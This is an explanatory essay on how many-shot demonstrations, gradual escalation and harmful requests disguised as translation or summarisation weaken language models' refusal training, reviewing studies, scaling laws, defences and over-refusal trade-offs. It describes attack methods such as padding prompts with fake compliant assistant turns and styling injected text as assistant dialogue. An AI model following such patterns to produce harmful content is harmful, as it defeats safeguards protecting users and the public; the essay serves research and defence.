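# How examples, step-by-step escalation and disguised tasks in a prompt can override a language model's refusal training

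## How a model learns from examples in its prompt and how it is trained to refuse

Large language models are programs that continue text. Developers first train them on very large collections of writing, then train them further to act as assistants. Part of this later stage, called refusal training, teaches them to decline requests for dangerous or abusive material. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce material that refusal training was meant to prevent.

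Some jailbreaks exploit a useful ability of language models, which is to learn a task from examples in the prompt. If the examples show an assistant answering harmful requests, the model may do the same. Related jailbreaks lead the model towards a harmful output in small steps, or present a harmful request as a routine text task such as translation. Researchers disagree about how far these failures share a cause, and about whether more training can remove them or filters outside the model are needed.

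### Tokens, the context window and roles

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token averages about three quarters of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

The context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that a model can take in at once. Apart from what the model learned in training, everything it can use in a reply has to fit within that limit. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows*, this includes the developer's standing instructions, every message in the conversation, documents, images, tool results and the reply itself. Each reply then becomes part of the input for the next turn, so the model's own earlier answers can act as examples just as much as text that someone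 else supplied.

Developers of chat models divide the context by role, using special tokens to mark where each message begins and whether it belongs to the system (standing instructions, usually from whoever built the application), the user, or the assistant (the model). Many models also have a role for output from tools such as web search. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes how training gives these labels their meaning. System text carries authority, and in training it never contains instructions to do something bad. User and tool text can contain anything, including typos, rude words and harmful requests. Training optimises the assistant text, which usually shows the model following instructions while keeping within its limits.

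OpenAI has published a ranking, which it calls the chain of command, for resolving conflicts between instructions from different roles. The platform (OpenAI itself) comes first, then the developer, then the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, placed root-level rules above a set of defaults that developers or users could override.

Developers, users and outside writers can all put text into the context. A developer writes the system message and, when calling the model through a programming interface, can often write everything else too, including earlier assistant turns that the model never produced. A user writes messages and attaches files. Anyone who writes a web page, an email or a shared document also adds text to the context whenever a model reads it, perhaps without the user noticing. These differences in access affect which attacks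 a person can carry out. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that consumer chat products at the time did not let people insert invented earlier turns, which the standard form of the attack they studied relied on.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) suggests that models often go by a passage's style rather than its role label, so the labels limit the damage less than they could. In one experiment, the researchers put an entire conversation inside the tags for tool output and used the models' internal representations to see which role each passage seemed to have. Passages in the style of an assistant still registered as 85 to 98% assistant text. A document that reads like a dialogue may therefore influence a model more than its label should allow.

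### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is when a model picks up a task or behaviour from its prompt alone, with no change to its weights. Suppose a prompt contains the pairs "sea, mer", "bread, pain" and "house, maison", and then the word "dog". A capable model will continue with "chien", even though the prompt contains no instruction to translate. Each pair is called a demonstration, or shot. A few-shot prompt has a handful of shots, and a many-shot prompt has hundreds or more.

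*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) formally describes how a model learns from examples in its prompt. The prompt contains pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ) that all follow some rule f, so that f(xᵢ) = yᵢ, and then a new input. The model predicts the output that f would give for that input.

With a longer prompt, a model can learn much more than word pairs. Google's developer guide *Long context* describes giving a Gemini model a 500-page reference grammar, a dictionary and about 400 parallel sentences in Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person working from the same materials. The guide also says that prompts with very many examples can match fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights) on some tasks.

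Besides a subject, a set of question-and-answer pairs has a typical length, a tone, a layout and a pattern of which requests the assistant agrees to. A model that is good at continuing patterns can pick up any of these, including the pattern of agreement, which refusal training is meant to hold fixed.

### How training produces refusals

Pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, teaches a model only to predict the next token. Because this doesn't specifically teach the model to refuse requests, developers add refusal training afterwards, mostly using three methods, which they often combine.

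Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of conversations. Each item pairs a prompt with a response that people wrote or approved, and training raises the probability of each token in that response. To teach refusal, developers include harmful requests paired with polite refusals. They also include harmless requests that sound alarming, paired with proper answers, because otherwise the model may learn to decline anything containing a suspicious word. Since the model learns by imitation, what it learns depends a good deal on which requests the set covers.

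In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, which are then scored. Usually, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which one people would prefer. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Refusing a harmful request gets a high score, and complying gets a low one. Because the model writes the responses, training can correct mistakes it actually makes, including ones that nobody thought to cover in a set of examples.

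Preference optimisation trains the model directly on comparisons between responses, without a separate reward model. Each comparison has a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. The best-known version, direct preference optimisation (2023), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the baseline. For a harmful request, the preferred response is a refusal and the rejected one is a compliant answer, so training makes the compliant answer less likely as well as making the refusal more likely.

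All of these methods make a refusal far more likely to follow a harmful request, but the compliant answer still has some probability, and both probabilities depend on the rest of the context. Ackerman and Panickssery found that long runs of demonstrations could reverse the behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, even though it had been through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of this kind.

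### Three forms of the problem

A many-shot attack includes in the prompt many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Through in-context learning, these examples make the model more likely to comply with the next harmful request, which works against its training to refuse.

In step-by-step escalation, a user works towards a harmful output through requests that each look acceptable. Earlier replies stay in the context, so the model reads every step it has already accepted before it responds to the next one.

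A disguised task is a harmful request presented as routine text work, such as translation, summarisation or classification. The harmful content is in the text the model is asked to process, and refusal training may have included few requests of that kind.

### Two measures of failure

Negative log-likelihood measures how unlikely a model finds a given response; lower means more likely. For a response a to a prompt p it is

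NLL = −ln P(a | p).

Take a response of three tokens, to which the model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in turn. The probability of the whole response is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, and its negative log-likelihood is about 4.6. If demonstrations earlier in the prompt raise the three probabilities to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, the product is 0.2 and the negative log-likelihood falls to about 1.6. Long responses score higher simply because every token adds something, so Ackerman and Panickssery averaged over tokens, which would turn these figures into about 1.5 and 0.5. Anil and colleagues took the average over many final requests and many random draws of demonstrations:

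NLL = E[−log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)],

where the qᵢ and aᵢ are the questions and harmful answers in the demonstrations, q\* is the final request and a\* is a compliant answer to it.

This measure can detect changes in the probability of very rare events. If the probability of a harmful response rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the negative log-likelihood drops from 13.8 to 9.2. Someone who sampled a hundred replies in each condition would most likely see no harmful reply in either. However, the measure scores only one particular wording, and a model might comply using different words. It also requires access to the model's probabilities, so Anil and colleagues could not include Google DeepMind's models in that part of their work.

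Attack success rate is closer to what most people want to know. It is the share of harmful requests in a test that get an answer a judge classifies as harmful or compliant. For example, 30 such answers to 200 requests give a rate of 15%. Anil and colleagues used an automatic classifier that detects refusals. Ackerman and Panickssery used two other language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, to judge whether each reply was appropriate. The rate therefore depends on the judge as well as the model being tested.

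A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. Careful studies of defences therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Ackerman and Panickssery used 200 prompts that look toxic but are harmless and 200 that a model should refuse.

### Few-shot work in 2023 and the growth of context windows

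Researchers described short versions of these attacks before long contexts were common. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, by Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (May 2023), presented an early taxonomy of jailbreaks that includes misleading examples that change what the task appears to be and malicious tasks hidden behind different ones. Its definition of a jailbreak was broader than the one now common because it depended on the developer's intent. Getting an application built for Spanish translation to produce Hindi counted as a jailbreak, even though the output was harmless.

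In the main few-shot study, from October 2023, Wei and colleagues showed that a few examples of compliance weakened refusals in several models, even when the examples had nothing to do with the final request, and that a few examples of refusal strengthened them. In one test on Meta's Llama 2, adding examples of refusal cut the success rate of a different attack, which used character strings found by automated search, from 21% to zero.

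Wei and colleagues also offered a simple model of why so few examples might matter. They treated a language model's output as a mixture of a harmful source and a safe one:

P = λP_H + (1 − λ)P_S.

Refusal training makes λ, the weight on the harmful source, small, though they thought it unrealistic to expect exactly zero. A demonstration of compliance is more probable under the harmful source than under the safe one, so reading it shifts weight toward the harmful source. In their theorem, the number of demonstrations sufficient for the attack grows slowly, with ln(1/λ). Reducing λ from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the logarithm, from 6.9 to 13.8. For demonstrations of refusal, the corresponding term is ln(1/(1 − λ)), which is close to zero in a well-trained model. This fits their finding that one or two refusals were enough for the defence.

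The theorem rests on strong assumptions. The most doubtful is that earlier conversation changes only the balance between the two sources, not the answers each one gives. Real models presumably cannot be separated into two such fixed sources. Still, the theorem gives a reason to suspect that making harmful answers rarer will not by itself make a model robust to examples.

In early 2023, small context windows limited the size of such experiments. A window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). Llama 2's limit of 4,096 tokens restricted how many demonstrations Anil and colleagues could try on it. By April 2024, when Anthropic published that post, some models accepted a million tokens or more. Anil and colleagues tested hundreds of demonstrations on models with longer windows and found that the effect kept growing as they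 added more.

Context windows of about a million tokens are now common. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives that figure for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Google says many of its Gemini models have windows of a million tokens or more, and equates a million tokens with eight average English novels. Chinese developers have also reached this size. MiniMax's M4 has a one-million-token window, according to TechNode's *MiniMax launches M4 flagship model with million-token context and domestic chip support* (2026). A few models have larger windows, including a four-million-token model that Subquadratic announced on December 2 in *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026). Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as the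 window fills, so these limits are a poorer guide to how much text a model uses well than to how much fits.

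## The view that many-shot attacks are ordinary learning from examples

Wei and colleagues used only a few demonstrations, but their theorem suggested that a longer series could outweigh refusal training even in a model that very rarely gives harmful answers. Anil and colleagues tried hundreds, and came to think that a model under a many-shot attack learns to comply in much the same way that a model learns to translate from pairs of words. If they are right, developers may struggle to stop the attack without also damaging the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, which is one of the most useful abilities of language models.

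The main evidence for this view is that, as the number of examples grows, harmful and harmless tasks produce curves of the same shape. Later work has mostly confirmed that more examples increase compliance, but it has weakened the case for inferring the curve's cause from its shape.

### Results with up to 256 demonstrations

Anil and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and Mistral 7B. They did most of the detailed work on Claude 2.0. Some tests used requests that break AI companies' usage policies on violence and hate, deception, discrimination, or illegal or regulated goods. Others used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, or harmless questions that the model failed by giving an insulting reply. On the policy-breaking requests, the team's refusal classifier agreed with human labels in about 98% of 2,000 test cases.

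On Claude 2.0, the researchers reported no effect with 5 demonstrations and a consistent effect with 256. Their figures for the policy-breaking requests go up to 205 demonstrations and show the effect increasing gradually.

| Demonstrations | Harmful answers, lowest of the four categories | Harmful answers, highest of the four categories |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% |
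| 128 | 28.9% | 64.5% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% |

"Consistent" therefore means that the attack worked on a large share of requests in every category. With 205 demonstrations, Claude 2.0 still refused most requests about violence and hate. But the attack's success rates were still rising when the prompts reached about 70,000 tokens.

Other behaviour changed after fewer demonstrations. Claude 2.0 gave insulting replies more than half the time after about 8 demonstrations, and more than 90% of the time after 256. With more than 128 demonstrations, all five models gave the psychopathic answer to nearly every personality question. These results are weaker signs of danger, since a one-word answer to a questionnaire doesn't help anyone do harm, but they show that the number of examples needed to have an effect depends heavily on the behaviour.

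A separate part of the team, using its own code, repeated the test on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Claude 2.0 complied with none of 200 requests when asked directly, but with 31% of them when given 128 demonstrations.

Outside researchers could not repeat the main experiments exactly, because the team used private models, data and code. The paper also has no error bars. Anil and colleagues argued that, with a fixed computing budget, showing the same trend on many datasets was more valuable than measuring it precisely on one. That seems a fair defence of the broad claim that compliance rises with the number of examples, but a weaker defence of claims about the exact shape and steepness of a curve, where small errors matter more.

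### The power law

On every task they tried, Anil and colleagues found that the average negative log-likelihood of harmful answers followed a power law:

expected NLL = C · n^(−α) + K.

Here n is the number of demonstrations. C sets the height of the curve and equals the negative log-likelihood after one demonstration when K is zero. The exponent α sets how fast the curve falls as n grows. K is the lower limit that the curve approaches as n grows.

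When K is zero, taking logarithms gives log NLL = log C − α log n. On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with intercept log C and slope −α. When K is above zero, the line bends and flattens as NLL approaches K. In tests on several models, the points fell on a straight line once there were enough demonstrations.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0, and that a model starts to comply when the negative log-likelihood falls to 1. Then 8/√n must equal 1, so n is 64. More generally, when K is 0, reaching a target negative log-likelihood T takes (C/T)^(1/α) examples. The table shows the effect of changing one value at a time.

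| Change | C | α | K | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 |
| Double C | 16 | 0.5 | 0 | 256 |
| Halve α | 8 | 0.25 | 0 | 4,096 |
| Raise the floor to 0.5 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 256 |
| Raise the floor to 1 | 8 | 0.5 | 1 | No number is enough |

Doubling C makes the attacker's prompt four times as long, and halving α makes it 64 times as long. If each demonstration took 300 tokens, the starting case would need about 19,000 tokens, the doubled C about 77,000, and the halved α about 1.2 million, more than most current context windows hold. This is why Anil and colleagues judged defences mainly by whether they changed the slope. In their experiments, fine-tuning raised the intercept but left the slope almost unchanged.

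The formula has some limits. Researchers often describe the intercept as the chance of a harmful answer with no examples at all, but the formula has no value at n = 0, because n^(−α) grows without limit as n approaches zero. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues tried a variant that avoids this:

NLL = C · (1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K.

At n = 0 this gives C + K. The extra constant n_c marks roughly where the curve starts to fall substantially. The variant fit the results for small numbers of demonstrations better, although the researchers acknowledged that some of the improvement might come from having an extra adjustable constant.

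The law also doesn't directly predict how often a model will comply, because negative log-likelihood measures how unlikely particular wordings are. For long answers to policy-breaking requests, the negative log-likelihood summed over all tokens was in the hundreds, so the model would almost never have produced those exact texts. Yet Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to many requests of the same kinds. Predicting a success rate from the law requires first finding, for each test, the level of negative log-likelihood that corresponds to compliance.

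The team's measurement method also makes the curves look smoother. A model computes a probability for every token it reads, so one pass through a prompt with 200 demonstrations gives a measurement after each one. Neighbouring points on the curve therefore share nearly all their text. Anil and colleagues chose this method to reduce random variation, even though it introduces some bias.

### Why the researchers saw ordinary learning

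To test the connection, Anil and colleagues measured learning from examples on six datasets unrelated to safety, including tests of logic, trivia and common sense. On all of them, the negative log-likelihood of the target answers also fell roughly as a power law. They called this "some evidence" of related mechanisms. The comparison is loose because the harmless and harmful curves differ in training as well as task. They ran the harmless tasks on the base model from which Anthropic had made Claude 2.0, while the harmful curves for Claude 2.0 came from the finished assistant.

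On Claude 2.0, the curves for the four categories of policy-breaking request also had similar exponents, even though the content was very different. A general ability to continue patterns would explain this better than four separate gaps in refusal training. The similarity would also fit any other general effect of a long prompt, such as refusals becoming less reliable as the context fills up.

Anil and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. They fitted a separate curve to each of several models in the Claude 2.0 family, which had different numbers of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) and had all been through reinforcement learning. Larger models tended to need fewer demonstrations to reach a given chance of success, and their curves had larger exponents. The team's announcement of the work explained that larger models tend to learn better from examples on at least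 some tasks, so they ought to be more exposed to the attack if it is a case of such learning. The team found this worrying because larger models could also do more harm.

An appendix to the paper by Anil and colleagues complicates the argument about model size. They tested an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on two harmless tasks, the question set TruthfulQA and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. A formula with one exponent for all sizes fitted both well. The larger models started from a better level but did not learn faster from each added example. The same formula failed on the psychopathy questions, so the link between size and speed of learning depends on the task. The paper's wording also became slightly more cautious. The attack "tends to be" more effective on larger models in the April 2024 version, and is "often" more effective on them in the conference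 version.

Anil and colleagues also asked whether a simple mechanism could produce a power law. In their toy model, early layers compress each demonstration into a vector (a list of numbers). One attention head, a component of the language model that gathers information from earlier tokens, averages these vectors. Later layers use that average and the final question to produce the answer.

The average of n randomly chosen vectors typically misses the long-run mean by an amount proportional to 1/√n. Misses in opposite directions cancel out, so their direct effect on the chance of success averages to zero. What remains depends on the square of the miss, which is proportional to 1/n. Hence

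average chance of success = limit + c/n + smaller terms,

where c is a constant. This is a power law with an exponent of 1. A second route leads to the same exponent: attention to the token that marks the start of the text shrinks roughly as 1/n as demonstrations accumulate.

The toy model shows that a power law could arise from simple averaging. It cannot explain the finding about model size, because its exponent is always 1, at least for the measure the team used, while the fitted exponents differed between models. The team left testing the mechanism to later work.

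The main text of the paper presents the toy model as a study of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) had reported that disabling these heads removed almost all in-context learning in small models made only of attention layers. Its evidence was only suggestive for models that also had the other standard type of layer. Later, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tested the effects of disabling induction heads and function-vector heads separately. Function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task, mattered more for accuracy with a few examples. The toy model's averaging head is a simplified version of earlier findings about function vectors, so this result is less of a problem for the model than it might seem. But these studies concern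 ordinary tasks and don't show whether the same heads are at work when a model stops refusing.

### Whether similar curves point to a shared cause

Power laws can appear where no learning takes place. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines models that make many independent attempts at the same problem. The model can't learn from one attempt to the next, yet the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law in the number of attempts. The same pattern appears when the attempts are jailbreaks. For each problem alone, the fall is exponential, which is much faster. The power law comes from averaging over a set of problems in which a few are extremely hard.

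This can happen, for example, if the curve for each request is e^(−rn) and the rate r varies between requests with density e^(−r). The average over all requests is then 1/(1 + n), which soon looks like a straight line on a log-log plot, although no single request's curve does. Anil and colleagues also averaged over many requests, on both harmful and harmless tasks, so their power laws could partly reflect the mix of requests in each dataset. Separate curves for individual requests would help to settle this.

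Other formulas fit the data about as well as the power law. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) compared four formulas: the power law, its bounded variant, a logistic (S-shaped) curve, and a law that treats the model as inferring which task it faces. The tests covered reasoning, personality questions and harmful requests, and used seven models from Google and Meta with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The average error, as a share of the average probability, ranged only from 16.0% for the logistic curve to 16.8% for the power law, and most of the differences between formulas were not statistically significant. If different formulas describe the data about equally well, a good fit to one of them reveals little about the process inside the model.

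The choice of formula matters more for forecasting. Arora and colleagues also fitted the formulas to the first 5% of each curve from small models they had trained on artificial data, then checked how well they predicted the rest. The errors ranged from 4.9% for the inference-based law to 11.4% for the bounded power law, with the ordinary power law at 6.2%. These errors suggest some caution about using a curve measured at 200 demonstrations to predict results at 5,000.

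That forecast depends partly on whether the curves eventually flatten. For ordinary tasks, *Context Scaling* (2026), a survey published in November, describes a law in which performance levels off as the prompt gets longer and drops when the prompt exceeds the context window. The law fitted three tasks across a thousandfold range of training compute. If many-shot attacks are ordinary learning, they should presumably level off too, but that would protect a model only if it happened before the model started to comply. In the 2024 experiments, the rates were already high before any levelling off appeared.

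Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) challenged this view most directly in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* They tested open models from Meta and Alibaba's Qwen series, with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Attack success rates sometimes fell as the number of examples grew, then rose again near the maximum length. Total context length mattered more than the number of examples. They concluded that something beyond in-context learning must be involved, since more examples ordinarily help a model learn a task.

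Their study does not directly refute the power law. They measured success rates on 50 requests, as judged by GPT-4o, and varied the instructions that came with the examples, whereas the law describes negative log-likelihood. The probability of a particular answer could change smoothly even if the success rate changed unevenly. Still, an account based only on learning from examples does not predict that length itself would matter so much. Arora and colleagues also found that many of their models deteriorated near the end of the context window, so they discarded the last tenth of the data. Learning from examples and a general weakening of refusals over long contexts probably both contribute, in proportions that vary between models.

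Another test is to change one ability and see whether the other changes too. Anil and colleagues had warned that if the attack and ordinary learning use the same circuits, it may be hard to block one without harming the other. Ackerman and Panickssery first reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using up to 48 demonstrations. (Panickssery was also an author of the 2024 paper, so the replication was not fully independent.) They then trained the model to resist the attack. The slope for harmful answers became much flatter, and on some datasets it disappeared. But the model did as well as before at labeling the digits in a string as odd or even, a harmless task that it could learn only from examples.

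This result counts against the most pessimistic reading, in which any effective defence must damage useful learning. It does not show that the mechanisms are separate, because the training may have taught the model when to follow a pattern without changing how it follows them. The evidence is also limited to one small model and one simple harmless task.

The finding that harmful compliance rises with the number of examples has held up better than the argument from curve shapes. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) reports this rise in every model it covers, all of which handle images as well as text. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) also describes an effect that grows with the number of examples, and interprets it as a temporary adaptation resembling fine-tuning. Both papers support the view that models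 learn to comply from the examples in the prompt, though how they do so remains in dispute.

### The decision to publish

Anthropic made the work public on April 2, 2024, after sharing the details in confidence with academic researchers and competing AI companies and adding some protections to its own systems. Anil and colleagues describe a meeting where they disclosed the attack to many language model developers and presented what they had learned about defences.

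In the announcement, Anil and colleagues gave four reasons for publishing. They had found the problem hard to fix and wanted more researchers to work on it. They hoped to encourage developers to share such weaknesses openly. They thought others would probably discover the attack soon, if no one else already had, because it was simple. They did not think the models of the time posed truly catastrophic risks, so they considered it a good time to work on jailbreaks, before stronger models arrived.

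The paper acknowledges that malicious people could easily adopt the method, but argues that the benefits of disclosure outweigh this risk. It also raises the possibility that nobody will ever fully fix the problem, and suggests that its findings could influence public policy in that case.

The argument about rediscovery was strong, because Rao et al. and Wei et al. had already published short versions of the attack in 2023. The hope of attracting work on defences also had some basis, because Ackerman and Panickssery's training experiments built directly on the paper. The argument from limited danger applied only to the models of early 2024. A developer that found a comparable weakness in a much more capable model would have to weigh the danger again.

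## The view that refusal training misses harmful requests posed as translation or classification

Many jailbreaks contain no examples, so learning from examples cannot explain them. A model may refuse a direct question on a dangerous subject but process similar material when someone asks for a summary of it or writes in another language. One explanation is that refusal training uses mostly direct questions, many of them in English, and transfers poorly to other tasks and languages.

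If that is right, developers can fix much of the problem by adding what the training data lacks. Experiments partly support this, since training on more tasks and languages reduces harmful replies. But the improvement is uneven, and a model that learns not to process harmful documents may also start rejecting newspaper articles.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why refusal training fails. (Alexander Wei is not the Wei of the few-shot study.) One reason, which they called mismatched generalisation, is that pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than refusal training does, so it gives a model abilities that refusal training doesn't cover. When a request relies on one of these abilities, the model can follow the instruction but has not learned to refuse it.

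Their other reason was competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes the first two aims conflict with the third. This conflict can arise even when refusal training covered the request well.

A little mathematics helps to separate the two. In reinforcement learning, developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

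E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here r is the reward for response y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, KL measures how far their outputs differ, and β is the weight of the penalty. A model that reached the exact optimum would satisfy

odds of refusing = starting odds × e^(d/β),

where the odds compare refusing with complying, and d is the reward for refusing minus the reward for complying.

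As an invented example, suppose d/β is 10, so training multiplies the odds of refusal by about 22,000. If the starting model's odds of refusing are 1 to 100, the trained model's odds are 220 to 1. But if a prompt's wording makes refusal a very unnatural continuation, with starting odds of one to a million, the trained model refuses only about 2% of the time. This failure is a case of competing objectives. In mismatched generalisation, a different failure, the prompt is so unlike the training data that the factor of 22,000 may not apply.

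Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt made the first point about InstructGPT, an OpenAI model whose training objective included both this penalty and a term for predicting ordinary text. They argued that such an objective creates a trade-off between safety and pretraining that a larger model or more data would not remove.

The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, and labelled the replies by hand. When asked directly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. The researchers also tried 28 attacks, some based on one or both failure modes and others taken from the internet. For every request, at least one attack worked on GPT-4 and at least one worked on Claude. These rates are for models from early 2023, but two of the comparisons still matter for the argument about coverage.

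Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. Role-play attacks almost never worked on it, although several worked on GPT-4 about half the time or more. Claude remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack, as one would expect if refusal training protects mainly against the kinds of request it includes. Claude also refused a harmless request presented as role play, which shows that a developer can train a model to refuse a category too broadly.

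Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt also compared GPT-4 with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, which usually could not make sense of requests written in a common text encoding. They marked 91% of its outcomes on these requests as unclear. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and some of its answers were harmful, so its greater capability gave it a weakness that the smaller model lacked. From this, they argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For instance, a filter that cannot read an encoding cannot recognise a harmful request written in it.

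They acknowledged that they had confirmed both hypotheses only indirectly, because they had no access to the companies' models and training data. This is a serious limitation, because after an attack succeeds, anyone can say that the training must have missed it. Predicting the failure beforehand would be better evidence, but that requires knowing what the training contained.

Later researchers have mostly kept the framework and tried to make it more precise. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines it by the domains of language that each stage of training covers, and says the specific reasons for these failures are still not well understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) examines whether a model that resists several techniques separately also resists combinations of them, which its refusal training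 may not have included.

Newer evidence also bears on competing objectives. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) compared 32 models with 3 billion to 235 billion parameters and concluded that post-training (the stages after pretraining) and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) may systematically weaken safety. Further training for other purposes could weaken refusals even of familiar requests, so a developer whose refusal training covered every type of request might still have to check that the model refused them after later training.

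Many-shot attacks are harder to explain as a gap in coverage, because they can work on requests that the model refuses when asked directly, as Anil and colleagues found with Claude 2.0. Refusal training probably included few long prompts full of compliant answers, and a defender of the coverage view could call that the gap. But if every unusual context counts as a gap, the view fits any jailbreak and predicts very little.

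### Training models to refuse harmful documents

For disguised tasks, the coverage view predicts more specifically that a model's willingness to handle the same harmful text will depend on the task. Fu and colleagues tested this in 2023 by pairing harmful documents with ordinary language tasks, and found that summarisation had the weakest safeguards. Fu, Xiao and colleagues tried to close the gap through training in a 2024 follow-up, *Cross-Task Defense*.

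They collected 2,000 harmful documents, averaging about 700 tokens. Some came from successful attacks on language models, and human annotators had labelled the others as harmful. Llama 2 7B, given a system message, wrote refusals for them. They then fine-tuned two small Meta models, Llama 1 7B and Llama 2 7B, on 20,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 10 to 2,000 refusals. In most runs, all the refusals concerned a single task: summarising, translating, judging sentiment, restoring capital letters, or predicting the next sentence.

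The table shows results for models whose refusal training covered only summarisation. The harmful-document columns give the average share of harmful documents that the model still processed in the other four tasks. The news columns give the share of 100 ordinary news articles that it still summarised.

| Refusals in training | Llama 1, harmful documents | Llama 1, news | Llama 2, harmful documents | Llama 2, news |
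|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.2% | 99% | 93.5% | 97% |
| 100 | 86.8% | 99% | 55.3% | 97% |
| 500 | 57.5% | 82% | 38.0% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 46.5% | 22% | 47.0% | 98% |
| 2,000 | 22.0% | 28% | 46.3% | 98% |

Refusals transferred between tasks. After training on 500 examples of refusing to summarise harmful documents, Llama 2 processed only 38% of harmful documents in tasks for which it had no refusal examples. So a developer would not need to train refusals separately for every text task. But the transfer was incomplete, and adding more refusals weakened it. If a shortage of examples were the only problem, Llama 2 should have kept improving.

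Llama 1 appears to have learned a much cruder rule. After training on 2,000 refusals, it processed few harmful documents, but it also refused to summarise most news articles. The training data may be partly responsible. The refusals came with instructions for a text task, while the harmless examples came from a general collection of instructions, so the model could treat any text task as a sign that it should refuse. An obvious thing to try would be adding harmless documents with the same task instructions to the training data.

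Fu and colleagues concluded that training on summarisation worked best for both models, and suggested protecting the most vulnerable task first. Their results support the conclusion about summarisation well for Llama 2, where it transferred best at every training size from 100 refusals upwards. For Llama 1, it transferred best only at 2,000 refusals, and at 500 it transferred worst of the five tasks.

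Spreading the refusals over all five tasks had mixed effects. It helped Llama 2 with restoring capital letters, which had been especially hard to protect. With 500 refusals for that task alone, the model still processed 75% of the harmful documents, but with the same number spread across the five tasks it processed 30%. The broader training made over-refusal worse in Llama 1, where the share of news articles it would summarise fell from 82% to 29% at 500 refusals. Wider coverage helped more in Llama 2, which could already tell harmful documents from harmless ones.

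### Transforming supplied text and producing new text

In these experiments, a model failed if it processed a harmful document in any way, even by labeling its sentiment. That standard is questionable, because a "negative" label doesn't give anyone new help in committing a crime, and many people have good reasons to label or translate such text. Moderators sort threats and abuse, court translators work on criminals' messages, and researchers label extremist writing. A model that refused all such text would be useless for this work.

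Safety research depends on models that will process harmful text. Pernisi, Hovy and Röttger (2024), in *Compromesso! Italian Many-Shot Jailbreaks Undermine the Safety of Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to judge whether replies to harmful Italian requests were safe. It agreed with a human annotator on 99% of 300 replies. If GPT-4 had refused to process this text, the researchers would have needed another judge or much more manual work.

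OpenAI's *Model Spec* has long treated such work as legitimate, although the rule has narrowed. Virtualization Review (2024) quoted the original May 2024 wording, which told the model to "never refuse" when a user supplied text and asked the model to transform or analyse it. This was an exception to earlier rules in the document, including those on privacy and sexual or gory material.

By October 2025, OpenAI was asking its models to comply with "limited requests" of this kind. The rule covered translating, paraphrasing, summarising, classifying, encoding, formatting and correcting grammar. OpenAI reasoned that a transformed copy adds little to the harm a person could already do with the original text, and that many simpler tools can make the same changes. It named content moderation and annotation among the legitimate uses.

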